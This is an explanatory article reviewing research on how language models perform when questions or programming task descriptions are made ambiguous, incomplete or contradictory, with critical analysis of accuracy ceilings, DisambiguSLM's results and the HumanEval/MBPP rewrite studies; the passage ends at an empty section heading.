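# How language models reason when questions are ambiguous or underspecified

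## What ambiguity is and what a fall in accuracy can mean

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by training on very large collections of writing. Researchers use benchmarks to test how well these models reason. A benchmark is a set of questions, each with a gold answer, which is the only answer counted as correct. Most benchmark questions are careful and complete, but ordinary users often forget to mention the year or the country, or write "it" when the word could refer to two different things.

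To measure how ambiguity affects accuracy, researchers take questions that models answer well, make the wording unclear, keep the original gold answer, and see how far accuracy falls. The fall is hard to interpret. It may come from fragile reasoning that works only when the wording is clear. But the rewritten question may also no longer have a single right answer, in which case a human expert would score lower too.

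### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

In everyday speech, people use "ambiguous" for several kinds of unclarity that philosophers and linguists distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives short examples of each. The word "bat" is ambiguous because it has two separate meanings, the animal and the club. The phrase "is bald" is vague because its one meaning has no sharp boundary, so some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. A speaker with three sisters who says they plan to visit "one of my sisters" has underspecified the visit, because the phrase is clear but leaves out which sister.

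Scholars disagree about how ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification are related. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and Vagueness* treats the first two as distinct kinds of uncertainty, while the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts vagueness in a word as a form of ambiguity. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) treats underspecification as a wider class that includes every ambiguous sentence, because a listener needs outside information to settle what such a sentence means.

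Experimenters use the terms even more loosely. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, call four kinds of question "underspecified". "What's the capital?" doesn't name a country. A question about "the Giants" could be about the football team or the baseball team. When the First World War broke out depends on whether the asker means the political or the military event, and a request for the "best" smartwatches gives no standard for "best". In the Stanford entry's terms, the Giants question is ambiguous and "best" is closer to vague.

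An ambiguous question is one whose words allow two or more distinct readings. An underspecified question leaves out information needed to settle on one answer. Many of the rewritten questions in the experiments use a vague reference, which is a pronoun or description, such as "it" or "the amount", that does not clearly pick out one thing. Despite the name, a vague reference usually creates ambiguity between two possible referents, not the kind of vagueness found in "bald", which has no sharp boundary.

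The different readings of a question may have different answers or the same one. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The correct answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) points out that "the tallest building in the world" can mean the one with the highest tip or the one with the highest occupied floor, and that the same building may be tallest by both measures. In that case, checking answers against a key would not reveal the ambiguity. Readings also differ in likelihood. Someone who asks whose face is on the ten-dollar bill probably means the American bill, though Canada and Australia also have dollars.

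A paraphrase changes a question's words but keeps its meaning. "Who voiced Kaa in the 1967 film?" and "What is the name of Kaa's voice actor in the 1967 film?" are paraphrases, so they have the same answer. Deleting "1967" does not produce a paraphrase, because the question then has a second correct answer. Nahum and colleagues note that models' answers sometimes change even under plain paraphrase, so part of a fall in accuracy after a question is rewritten may have nothing to do with ambiguity.

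Early datasets mostly tested whether models could recognize unclear language. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 sentence pairs. Human judges accepted GPT-4's account of the possible meanings 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the dataset's own. DUST (Wildenburg and colleagues, 2024) pairs 2,123 underspecified sentences with fuller versions, and the best model tested, Mistral 7B, told the two apart in 74% of comparisons. Those models are now old. More recently, *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) reports that an uncertainty score computed with GPT-5.4-mini tends to be higher on AmbiEnt's ambiguous items than on its clear ones.

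### The paired experiment

A different design is needed to measure how much unclear wording lowers accuracy. The experimenter starts with a clear question and its gold answer, then writes a fixed-answer rewrite, which is a less clear version still marked against the original gold answer. The model answers both versions, and the experimenter compares its accuracy on them across all the pairs. Using two versions of the same question controls for other sources of difficulty, such as an obscure subject, which may also make naturally occurring unclear questions harder.

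Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, write the comparison as a formula. Let $q$ be the complete question, $q_r$ its rewrite, $a(\cdot)$ the answer a system gives, and $S(a; q)$ the score of that answer as a reply to $q$. The effect of the rewrite is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_q\big[S(a(q_r); q) - S(a(q); q)\big],$$

the average change in score over all the questions. Note that $q$ stands after the semicolon both times. The system sees only the rewrite, but the marker grades its answer as a reply to the complete question.

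Wen and colleagues applied this to deep research agents, systems that search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. They tested GPT-5.4 with search tools and two smaller models trained specifically for this task. Another model rewrote the questions by removing limits on time or place, dropping the user's stated preferences, or replacing technical terms with generic ones ("NSAIDs" became "pain relievers"). Two of the researchers checked the rewrites, revising 6% to sound more natural and 8% to obscure the technical terms properly.

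Experimenters can report a fall in accuracy in absolute or relative terms, and the choice can change which model looks worse. A model that drops from 90% to 70% loses 20 percentage points, or about 22% of its original accuracy. A model that drops from 40% to 25% loses only 15 points, but that is 37.5% of its original accuracy.

Wen and colleagues found that the two specialized agents beat GPT-5.4 on complete questions and generally lost more points when the questions lost all their detail. They take this as a sign that stronger research agents are more sensitive to missing information. That may be right, but the difference in points lost can't establish it. Suppose missing detail lowers every model's score by a fifth. A model at 90% would drop 18 points to 72%, and a model at 50% would drop 10 points to 40%, even though both are equally sensitive.

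### Three causes of a fall

When a model solves the clear question but fails the rewrite, the most obvious explanation is that it reasoned badly about a question that can still be resolved. Suppose the rewrite is "Tom has 12 marbles and gives some to Ana, who now has 5 more than before. How many does he have left?" "Some" is imprecise, but the rest of the sentence shows that it means five, and "he" can only sensibly be Tom, so the answer is 7. A model that answers 17 has made a mistake and should be marked wrong.

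If we remove the words about Ana's five extra marbles, the question no longer has a single answer. The gold answer is still 7, but even a skilled model can't work that out from what remains. The sensible response is to ask how many marbles changed hands, or to abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer because the question does not support one. If only "7" is marked correct, either response scores zero, the same as a wrong guess.

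Accuracy can also fall because the marking rejects a sensible reading of a question. The question in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper, "Who is the richest club in the championship?", has Manchester City as its gold answer. GPT-4o answered Leicester City. The Championship is the second tier of English football, where Leicester has played, and Manchester City plays in the tier above. Whether Leicester was ever the richest club there depends on the year and on what "richest" means, but it fits the wording at least as well as Manchester City does.

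A model may give only one answer to an ambiguous question because it doesn't know the others. If it has only learned about the 2016 *Jungle Book*, it will say Scarlett Johansson. Tang and colleagues found that larger, more capable models could supply more of the correct answers, though even the strongest model they tested fell well short of the full set. A model may also recognize the ambiguity and still give a single confident answer. Earlier work reviewed by Tang and colleagues found that models often identify a question as ambiguous when asked directly, but answer it anyway in ordinary use.

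The paired score combines all these cases. To isolate bad reasoning, an experimenter would have to check that a careful reader could still recover the gold answer from the rewritten question. Wen and colleagues instead checked that the targeted information was gone, which suits their aim of measuring how well agents serve a user who leaves things out. Their agents' answers covered less of what the complete question required, but the cited sources supported the claims about as well as before. That looks more like competent work on a different question than a breakdown in reasoning.

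### The accuracy ceiling

To see how much ambiguity alone could lower accuracy, suppose a question has several readings, each with a different answer, and let $p(r)$ be the probability of reading $r$. Assume that the gold answer follows these probabilities, so a reading with probability 0.7 supplies the gold answer 70% of the time. Suppose also that a perfect reader knows these probabilities and the right answer under every reading, but cannot tell which reading the question's author had in mind.

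If this reader answers according to reading $r$, the expected score is $p(r)$. The best choice is therefore the most probable reading, and the best expected score is the largest $p(r)$. Mixing doesn't help. A reader who picks reading $r$ with probability $w(r)$ expects $\sum_r w(r)\,p(r)$, which is a weighted average of the $p(r)$ and so can't exceed the largest of them. For a set of $N$ questions, the accuracy ceiling is the average of these best scores:

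$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_r p_i(r).$$

When two readings of a question give the same answer, that answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the two readings. The highest possible accuracy on the question is the probability of its most likely answer, so it is 100% if the same building is tallest by every definition.

Statisticians call the gap between the ceiling and 100% the Bayes error. For a single question, Nahum and colleagues call the same quantity the "variation ratio" and use it as one measure of how ambiguous the question is.

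Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, prove the same limit for diagnosing students' mistakes. A student who writes −4 for (−2)² may have squared the 2 and then put the minus sign back, or may have multiplied −2 by 2. A program that sees only the exercise and the answer must misdiagnose at a rate of at least one minus the probability of the most likely cause. Xu and Yu also prove that reasoning at length first cannot lower this minimum error rate if the model generates its reasoning from only the same input and chance, because that reasoning adds no information about the student. The same argument applies to ambiguous questions. Longer reasoning may help a weak model reach the highest accuracy the input allows, but exceeding it requires new information, such as the reply to a clarifying question.

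For example, a model might answer 90 of 100 clear questions correctly. An experimenter then rewrites 40 of them so that each has two equally likely readings with different answers. A perfect reader would now score 80% on average, getting all 60 unchanged questions and half of the 40 rewritten ones right. If the model still answers correctly 90% of the time under whichever reading it takes, its expected score is 0.9 × 80% = 72%, even though its skill hasn't changed.

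Accuracy can fall further, because the gold answer was set before the question was reworded and may not match the most likely reading of the new wording. Suppose the original question asked whose face is on the Canadian ten-dollar bill, and the rewrite drops "Canadian". The gold answer is still the face on the Canadian bill, but most sensible readers will now name the one on the American bill. If all forty rewrites are like this, a model that always takes the natural reading gets all of them wrong and scores 0.9 × 60 = 54%.

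| Gold answer in the forty rewrites | Score | Absolute fall | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fits the more natural reading | 90% | 0 points | 0% |
| Two equally likely readings | 72% | 18 points | 20% |
| Always fits the less natural reading | 54% | 36 points | 40% |

The model reasons equally well in every row.

With a trustworthy ceiling, an experimenter could begin to separate the causes of a fall in accuracy. In the even-odds case, a score of 72% is 90% of the 80% ceiling, which matches the model's earlier accuracy of 90%, so ambiguity alone could explain the fall. A score of 60% would leave 12 points that ambiguity doesn't explain, and bad reasoning would be a plausible cause. A score of 88% would be above the ceiling. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) points out that a result near or above the best achievable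 one may be a sign that the model trained on the test. A model that has memorized the original question can fill in the missing detail.

Nobody knows $p(r)$ exactly. Researchers can collect answers from many people and treat their disagreement as a measure of ambiguity, but people also disagree through carelessness. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), a study of how well programs can label the emotion in a text, found that the estimated ceiling depended very strongly on the method of estimation, and that much of the raw disagreement over irony and offensiveness was noise. The 2025 work on optimal classification error reports that an earlier method even put the lowest possible error rate above the rate an existing image classifier had already achieved.

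## Reasoning tests rewritten with vague references

In April 2026, researchers used fixed-answer rewrites to test DisambiguSLM, a method they had built for clarifying unclear prompts. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, make questions from three well-known reasoning tests more ambiguous. With a plain prompt, the same model scored 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points lower on the rewritten questions than on the original tests.

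The rewriting instructions allowed GPT-4o-mini to make a reference vague, for example with an unclear pronoun, to leave out minor context, or to add mild logical uncertainty that a reader would have to resolve by inference. The new question still had to sound natural, be answerable through careful reasoning and keep the same correct answer. But the prompt included only the original question, so GPT-4o-mini had to preserve the gold answer without being told what it was, even though it gets most answers wrong on the hardest of the three tests.

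### What the three tests measure

GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in those fields wrote them so that a web search wouldn't give away the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with or studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after excluding cases they later found flawed. Skilled non-experts got 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

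The Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Its standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" means the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it mean the suitcase. Each test item uses one sentence from such a pair and offers two choices, so guessing scores 50%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that people should score close to 100%, because each sentence must be easy for a reader, ideally so easy that they don't notice the other reading. The standard collection has 285 sentences. AI systems trained for the task passed 90% in 2019.

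LIAR tests fact-checking. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, collected 12,836 short statements, mostly by American politicians, from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. PolitiFact's editors had graded each statement on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true". Experimenters often reduce the six grades to two, true and false.

### How far the scores fell

The researchers tried eleven ways of prompting. Plain prompting gives the model the question and an answer format. Chain of thought asks it to think step by step, "rephrase" asks it to restate the question more clearly first, and "step-back" asks it to consider the relevant principles first. The next six methods, from APE to SPO, automatically try out many candidate instructions to find better ones. The last is DisambiguSLM. In each cell of the table, the first number is the score on the original test, the second is accuracy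 on the rewrites, and the number in brackets is the change in points.

| Method | WSC | LIAR | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 72.4 → 66.8 (−5.6) | 63.5 → 58.9 (−4.6) | 38.9 → 36.5 (−2.4) |
| Chain of thought | 77.8 → 71.5 (−6.3) | 65.4 → 61.7 (−3.7) | 41.6 → 38.9 (−2.7) |
| Rephrase | 79.1 → 72.8 (−6.3) | 50.5 → 47.6 (−2.9) | 40.2 → 37.1 (−3.1) |
| Step-back | 78.7 → 73.1 (−5.6) | 62.8 → 60.8 (−2.0) | 42.4 → 39.7 (−2.7) |
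| APE | 80.2 → 74.6 (−5.6) | 65.9 → 62.4 (−3.5) | 41.1 → 38.8 (−2.3) |
| OPRO | 80.2 → 75.2 (−5.0) | 67.6 → 64.1 (−3.5) | 43.3 → 40.3 (−3.0) |
| PromptAgent | 82.7 → 77.4 (−5.3) | 64.1 → 62.0 (−2.1) | 41.3 → 39.2 (−2.1) |
| PromptBreeder | 76.7 → 70.9 (−5.8) | 63.2 → 60.1 (−3.1) | 40.9 → 38.5 (−2.4) |
| TextGrad | 78.0 → 72.0 (−6.0) | 65.7 → 62.7 (−3.0) | 40.2 → 38.9 (−1.3) |
| SPO | 82.0 → 77.9 (−4.1) | 67.1 → 64.8 (−2.3) | 43.6 → 41.1 (−2.5) |
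| DisambiguSLM | 85.2 → 82.6 (−2.6) | 69.0 → 68.9 (−0.1) | 44.0 → 42.8 (−1.2) |

The researchers describe plain prompting, chain of thought and "rephrase" as especially brittle on WSC and LIAR, where their scores fell by more points. As a percentage of the original score, plain prompting's losses were much closer together, at 7.7% on WSC, 7.2% on LIAR and 6.2% on GPQA.

A bigger problem is that the DisambiguSLM team almost certainly reused the original scores from an earlier paper. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported GPT-4o-mini's results for the first ten methods on these three tests and two others. All fifty numbers match the later ones to the decimal, and fresh runs would be very unlikely to reproduce every figure. Xiang and colleagues tested 150 WSC sentences and 198 GPQA questions, whereas the DisambiguSLM team rewrote 200 questions,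 apparently from each test, so the two sets can't be identical. Xiang and colleagues also scored GPQA and LIAR by F1, which combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives a certain answer) and recall (the share of cases with that correct answer that it finds), while the DisambiguSLM team describes its scores as accuracy. The falls in scores may therefore partly reflect different questions and, on two of the tests, a different measure.

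The samples are also small. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Plain prompting scored 66.8% on 200 rewritten WSC items, with a standard error of 3.3 points. The original score, from 150 items, has a standard error of 3.6 points. If we treat the two as separate samples, the standard error of their difference is about 4.9 points, so the fall of 5.6 points is barely larger than the error we'd expect by chance.

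All 33 scores fell, but every method answered the same 200 rewrites, so all eleven would have dropped together if the original questions happened to be harder than average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing results question by question, which removes this problem. Here that would mean running every method on the originals of the same 200 questions and counting how many answers changed from right to wrong.

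### How DisambiguSLM clears up a prompt

The researchers illustrate ambiguity with a story about two companies. Company B starts with $2,000, receives a transfer of $300 from the other company, and then invests 20% of "it". How much B has left depends on what "it" refers to.

| What "it" means | Amount invested | B has left |
|---|---|---|
| The transfer, $300 | $60 | $2,240 |
| The starting sum, $2,000 | $400 | $1,900 |
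| The new total, $2,300 | $460 | $1,840 |

If only one of these answers counts as correct and the three readings are equally likely, the accuracy ceiling is one in three.

DisambiguSLM is meant to settle such questions before the prompt reaches the main model. It uses a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, in three stages. In the first, the smaller model lists phrases that could cause trouble and labels each with a type of risk, such as an unclear reference or a missing assumption. It must not answer the question or resolve anything yet. For the two-company prompt, it should list "it".

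In the second stage, the program asks the small model twice, independently, what the risky phrase means. It turns each explanation into a list of numbers, $u$ and $v$, that represents its meaning, and computes their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and lower when they diverge. If the similarity is at least 0.8, the program treats the explanations as consistent and joins them. Otherwise, it gives both to the small model and asks for a single explanation that removes the conflict. In the third stage, the small model combines all the explanations into a short note, which goes to the main model along with the question.

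The similarity check may miss conflicts that change the answer. "B invests 20% of the transfer" and "B invests 20% of the new total" differ by only a few words, so their similarity could well be above 0.8. The program would then put both in the note as if they agreed, although they lead to answers $400 apart. Even when the program catches the conflict, the small model has no further information about what the writer meant, so it can only choose the more plausible reading. The researchers tell it not to introduce new assumptions, but it has to make one to choose a reading of a truly ambiguous prompt.

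DisambiguSLM still scored highest on the rewritten questions, averaging 64.8% across the three tests, compared with 61.3% for SPO, the next best method, and 54.1% for plain prompting. On the original questions from all five tests, it raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 61.6 to 68.6, Llama-3-70B's from 58.2 to 66.0 and DeepSeek-V3's from 59.2 to 66.3. SPO came second with all three models, between 1.5 and 2 points behind. Preparing DisambiguSLM cost 2 cents, compared with 15 cents for SPO and more than $13 for TextGrad.

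Most of this benefit did not depend on the ambiguity that the researchers added. DisambiguSLM beat plain prompting by an average of 7.8 points on the original versions of WSC, LIAR and GPQA and by 10.7 points on the rewrites, so the vaguer wording added only about 3 points to its lead. Its largest lead on the original tests was 12.8 points on WSC, where people are supposed to find every sentence clear. Chain of thought, which does not specifically address ambiguity, also gained 5.4 points there. Perhaps the note helps mainly by doing some of the reasoning in advance.

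Removing parts of the method lowered accuracy. The full version averaged 66.1 on the original three tests. Asking for one interpretation instead of two lowered the average to 63.5, and removing the step that resolves conflicts lowered it to 64.1. Using only the first stage, which flags risky phrases without explaining them, lowered it to 60.7. Replacing the small model with GPT-4o, which is far more capable, raised the full version's average only modestly, to 67.8.

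The researchers also asked each original question five times and counted how often the five answers were not all the same.

| Method | GPQA | LIAR | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 24.7% | 26.9% | 21.5% |
| SPO | 17.5% | 20.2% | 14.1% |
| DisambiguSLM | 11.2% | 12.5% | 7.8% |

More consistent answers aren't necessarily more correct. A note that specifies one reading will make the answers agree even if that reading is wrong. With DisambiguSLM, the most common of the five answers was wrong on 52.7% of GPQA questions, while the answers varied on only 11.2%. So on at least 41% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the same wrong answer all five times.

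To explain why the method works, the researchers measured attention, which is how heavily a language model weighs the other words in a prompt as it processes each one. In Llama-3-8B, on the two-company prompt, clarification shifted attention towards the words that matter for the answer. This shows that the note changes how one model processes one prompt, but not that the shift causes better answers, especially since the accuracy results come from other models. Attention weights add up to one, so any added sentence about a sum of money will draw some attention away from the rest. A useful control would be a note that names the wrong sum. If attention became just as focused, then focus would be weak evidence that the model had understood the question. The researchers also define a "semantic risk" score that combines how widely attention spreads with the number of competing lines of reasoning,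 but they use it only as a way of thinking about the problem and never calculate it.

### Whether the rewrites stayed solvable

The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to keep every question solvable, but they don't report having people or another model check that it did. Without such a check, we can't tell how many of the wrong answers were reasoning mistakes rather than the result of unsolvable questions.

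Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) items are particularly easy to make unanswerable. The grammar of each sentence allows the pronoun to refer to more than one thing, and a word or two elsewhere shows which is meant. For example, a rewrite might change "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large" to "because it is the wrong size". The new sentence is natural English and only slightly vaguer, but "it" could now refer to either object, while the gold answer is still the trophy.

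*AmbiCoref* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) tested how much such small changes affect people's interpretations. In "Abby told Brittney that she hugged Courtney", "she" is clearly Abby. If "hugged" becomes "upset", "she" could be Abby or Brittney. Across four types of sentence, when the wording was meant to be clear, people chose the intended person 68% to 92% of the time. When it was meant to be ambiguous, most were unsure or said they couldn't tell.

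Even a rewrite with only one logical solution may not work for human readers. Davis (2022), in *Pragmatic constraints and pronoun reference disambiguation*, gives the example "Ann has two sons. Barbara has no children. Her children are in elementary school." "Her" can logically refer only to Ann, but Davis judges the sentence impossible in English because readers take it to refer to Barbara and run into a contradiction. Davis relied on intuition and did not test this on readers. Constraints like these make Winograd sentences hard to write. Kocijan and colleagues report that Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, wrote about three pairs an hour and dropped several that no phrasing could make natural. An automatic rewriter has to satisfy the same constraints while making the sentence vaguer.

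Models rarely signal that a pronoun has become unclear. In *Correct-Detect*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B the sentences from Yuan and colleagues' work and asked about each one three times, with answers on a five-step scale that included "mostly ambiguous". GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times for 43% of the clear sentences and 40% of the ambiguous ones. Three human annotators agreed on 22% of the clear sentences and 9% of the ambiguous ones. Shore and colleagues found that each model could resolve clear pronouns or recognize unclear ones, depending on the prompt, but couldn't do both well at once. On a WSC item with only two choices, a model has to pick one, so if the sentence no longer favours either, the model will be right about half the time.

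This lets us estimate how many ruined items would explain the fall. Suppose a share $x$ of the WSC rewrites became coin tosses and the rest stayed as easy as before. Accuracy with plain prompting would then fall by $x \times (72.4 - 50)$ points. Setting this equal to the actual fall of 5.6 points gives $x = 0.25$. So if GPT-4o-mini ruined one sentence in four, that alone would explain the fall, even if the reasoning were no worse.

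DisambiguSLM's results count against this explanation. If a quarter of the items could only be guessed, it should have lost $0.25 \times (85.2 - 50) = 8.8$ points, but it lost only 2.6. A note written from the question alone can't restore information that the rewrite removed, so the smaller fall suggests that most of the rewrites could still be solved and that the model reasoned worse on some of them with plain prompting. But the 2.6-point fall has a standard error of about 4 points, so this is weak evidence. GPT-4o-mini may also have memorized some of the WSC sentences, which have been on the web for years.

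Many LIAR statements lacked a clear answer before anyone rewrote them. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to rate the truth of 1,267 LIAR test statements, and it declined to rate 69 of them. One researcher read all 69 and judged every one impossible to assess without more information. Some were just headings, such as "On redistricting", which make no claim. The team then collected 1,957 newer PolitiFact statements and had three people label each one. They judged 449 impossible to assess from the statement alone and another 581 hard.

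Some of the truth grades also depend on how the fact-checker read a vague word. In one statement in Wang's dataset, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi promises that "everybody" will have lower rates and better care under the new health care law. PolitiFact graded it false because it took "everybody" to mean every single person. A reader who took it to mean people in general might grade it differently. Wang's team rechecked a sample of PolitiFact's verdicts and mostly agreed with them, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. But they could see PolitiFact's full analysis, which a model doesn't get. Reducing six grades to two adds another arbitrary cutoff, since a "half true" statement has to go on one side or the other.

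Clearer wording does little for statements like these. When Xiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini restate each question as unambiguously as possible before answering, its score rose from 72.4 to 79.1 on WSC but fell from 63.5 to 50.5 on LIAR. The DisambiguSLM team acknowledges that its method can't supply missing facts either. Its example is a claim that "the governor" said "the tax plan" would help middle-class families. The small model can detect that the plan is unspecified and suggest what "help" might mean, but it can't look up what the plan did.

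Orlovskiy, Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection*, measured how much the missing facts matter. They gave GPT-4 the 1,030 newer statements that people had labelled hard or impossible and allowed it to abstain. It gave a verdict on 17% of them from the statements alone. When the researchers added PolitiFact's article about each statement, with the final grade removed, it gave a verdict on 69%, and 99% of those verdicts were correct. The statements most often lacked a speaker, a place, a date or the subject under discussion. The rewriting instructions allowed GPT-4o-mini to remove such details if it considered them minor.

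## Programming tasks with vague, incomplete or contradictory descriptions

Programming benchmarks use a set of automatic tests in place of a gold answer. Each test runs the model's program on an input and compares the output with the expected one. Very different programs can pass, but only if they produce the expected outputs. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks solved by the first program a model writes.

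In *When Prompts Go Wrong* (July 2025), Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the descriptions in two standard sets of short Python tasks, while keeping the original tests. HumanEval has 164 hand-written tasks, each with a function header, a description and usually some worked examples. MBPP has 974 tasks for beginners, most described in one sentence. GPT-4 wrote three versions of each description. The incomplete version leaves out an essential detail, the ambiguous version allows several interpretations, and the contradictory version contains conflicting requirements.

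Unlike the DisambiguSLM team, Larbi and colleagues had people check the rewrites. Five researchers independently judged whether a real user could plausibly write each description and whether it had the intended flaw. They rated 85% as natural and found the flaw in 93%. The team repaired the rest by hand, for instance by deleting a parameter or adding a conflicting example, until the reviewers accepted them all.

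### One task, three rewrites

One MBPP task asks for a function that computes the volume of a triangular prism. The program should multiply the area of the triangle by the length of the prism:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,h\,l.$$

If the triangle has base 8 and height 6 and the prism is 10 long, the volume is 240. The model wrote a correct program from the original description, but not from the rewrites.

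| Version | What changed | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | The word "triangular" is missing | Expected the user to supply the area of the base |
| Ambiguous | The prism is now a "three-sided form stretched across a distance" | Computed only the area of the triangle |
| Contradictory | The description mixes a request for code with one for a written formula | Returned both the result and the formula |

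With the ambiguous description, the model made a real mistake, because its program ignored a distance that the description mentions. With the incomplete description, the program takes the base area as an input. This is reasonable because the volume of any prism is its base area times its length, and the description doesn't say that the base is a triangle. The program fails only because the tests supply the triangle's measurements instead. With the contradictory description, the model tried to satisfy both demands.

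### How far the scores fell

Larbi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and six open models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives pass@1 as a percentage.

| Model | HumanEval, original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory | MBPP, original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 37.8 | 25.0 | 24.4 | 4.3 | 31.9 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 13.6 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.0 | 29.3 | 26.8 | 4.9 | 37.1 | 21.7 | 22.6 | 17.7 |
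| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 75.6 | 53.0 | 41.5 | 8.5 | 43.8 | 27.8 | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 71.3 | 48.8 | 44.5 | 9.1 | 46.5 | 30.3 | 29.9 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.3 | 56.1 | 54.9 | 4.3 | 46.8 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 | 50.3 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 | 38.6 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 8.4 |

On HumanEval, the seven models lost an average of 22 points on incomplete descriptions, 27 on ambiguous ones and 61 on contradictory ones. On MBPP, the average losses were 18, 17 and 25 points, respectively. Individual losses ranged from 11.6 to 77.5 points, although Larbi and colleagues summarize them as 20 to 40.

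They also describe the larger models as more resilient. The larger models usually scored higher on the flawed descriptions, but they often scored higher on the original ones too, and they did not consistently lose a smaller share of their score. On ambiguous HumanEval tasks, the smaller Qwen2.5 lost 31% of its original score and the larger one lost 35%. The loss also grew with size for CodeLlama, from 35% to 46%, but shrank for DeepSeek Coder, from 45% to 38%.

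Most of the failed programs ran normally but gave wrong results, so a user who checked only that the code ran would have missed these failures. With the original HumanEval descriptions, 24% of GPT-4's programs ran but failed at least one test. That share rose to 54% for incomplete descriptions, 65% for ambiguous ones and 89% for contradictory ones.

Larbi and colleagues also sorted 3,114 error messages from the larger models' failed programs and concluded that each kind of flaw produces its own kind of error. Their counts give this little support. The researchers link contradictory descriptions to name errors and value errors, but the original descriptions produced more of both. They link incomplete descriptions to "not found" errors based on 14 of 17 cases.

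Type errors, which Python typically raises when a function receives the wrong kind or number of inputs, made up 83% of all the errors. Incomplete descriptions produced 37% of the type errors, more than any other version. For example, a prism function that expects a base area and a length would fail this way if a test passed it three measurements. So many of the errors may come from models wrongly guessing what inputs the tests would supply.

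### What a fixed test suite rewards

Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyCoder*, give definitions that help explain what these scores mean. Let $R$ be the requirements in a description, $H$ the set of programs that satisfy them, and $H^*$ the set of programs the user would accept. If the description omits a requirement $r$, then

$$H^* = \{h : h \text{ satisfies } R \cup \{r\}\} \subset H.$$

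When a description is vague or incomplete, some programs do everything it asks and are still wrong for the user. If the requirements contradict each other, no program can satisfy them all, so $H$ is empty. A model can then pass the original tests only by ignoring the part of the description that GPT-4 changed.

The conflict is often worded so that ignoring the change would be odd. One MBPP task asks for the *n* smallest items in a dataset, and its contradictory version adds "but return one item only". Most readers would take the "but" as a correction and return one item. The tests still require *n* items, so a model that reads the description sensibly gets a low score, as with the Canadian banknote question.

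Some task descriptions rewritten to be contradictory don't contain a contradiction. HumanEval has a task that swaps upper and lower case, so that "Hello" becomes "hELLO". The rewrite asks the program to capitalize the lowercase letters and leave the capitals alone. This request is clear, but it turns "Hello" into "HELLO", so a program that follows it fails the original test.

The incomplete rewrites vary just as much. One MBPP task is to check whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit. The incomplete version is to check only whether they differ, and no reasoning could recover the original task from it. The ambiguous version is to check whether the numbers are "distinguishable through a minimal binary alteration", which is awkward, but a programmer could probably work it out. A programmer could probably also work out the ambiguous version of the case-swapping task, in which letters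 that "normally stand tall now crouch".

Larbi and colleagues say that their reviewers made sure each rewrite stayed faithful to the original task, but neither of the two review questions covered whether a programmer could still work out the intended program. For the incomplete descriptions, reviewers had to confirm that something important was missing, which makes the intended program harder to work out. The scores measure how often models produce the program a user had in mind after describing it badly, but not how many of the failures were avoidable.

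For an earlier benchmark, *HumanEvalComm* (2024), Wu and Fard edited HumanEval by hand and made sure that nobody could solve the incomplete versions without asking a question. Pass@1 fell by 35% to 52% for most models. Vague wording alone often did no harm, because the function header and worked examples still showed what was required.

### When examples fill the gap

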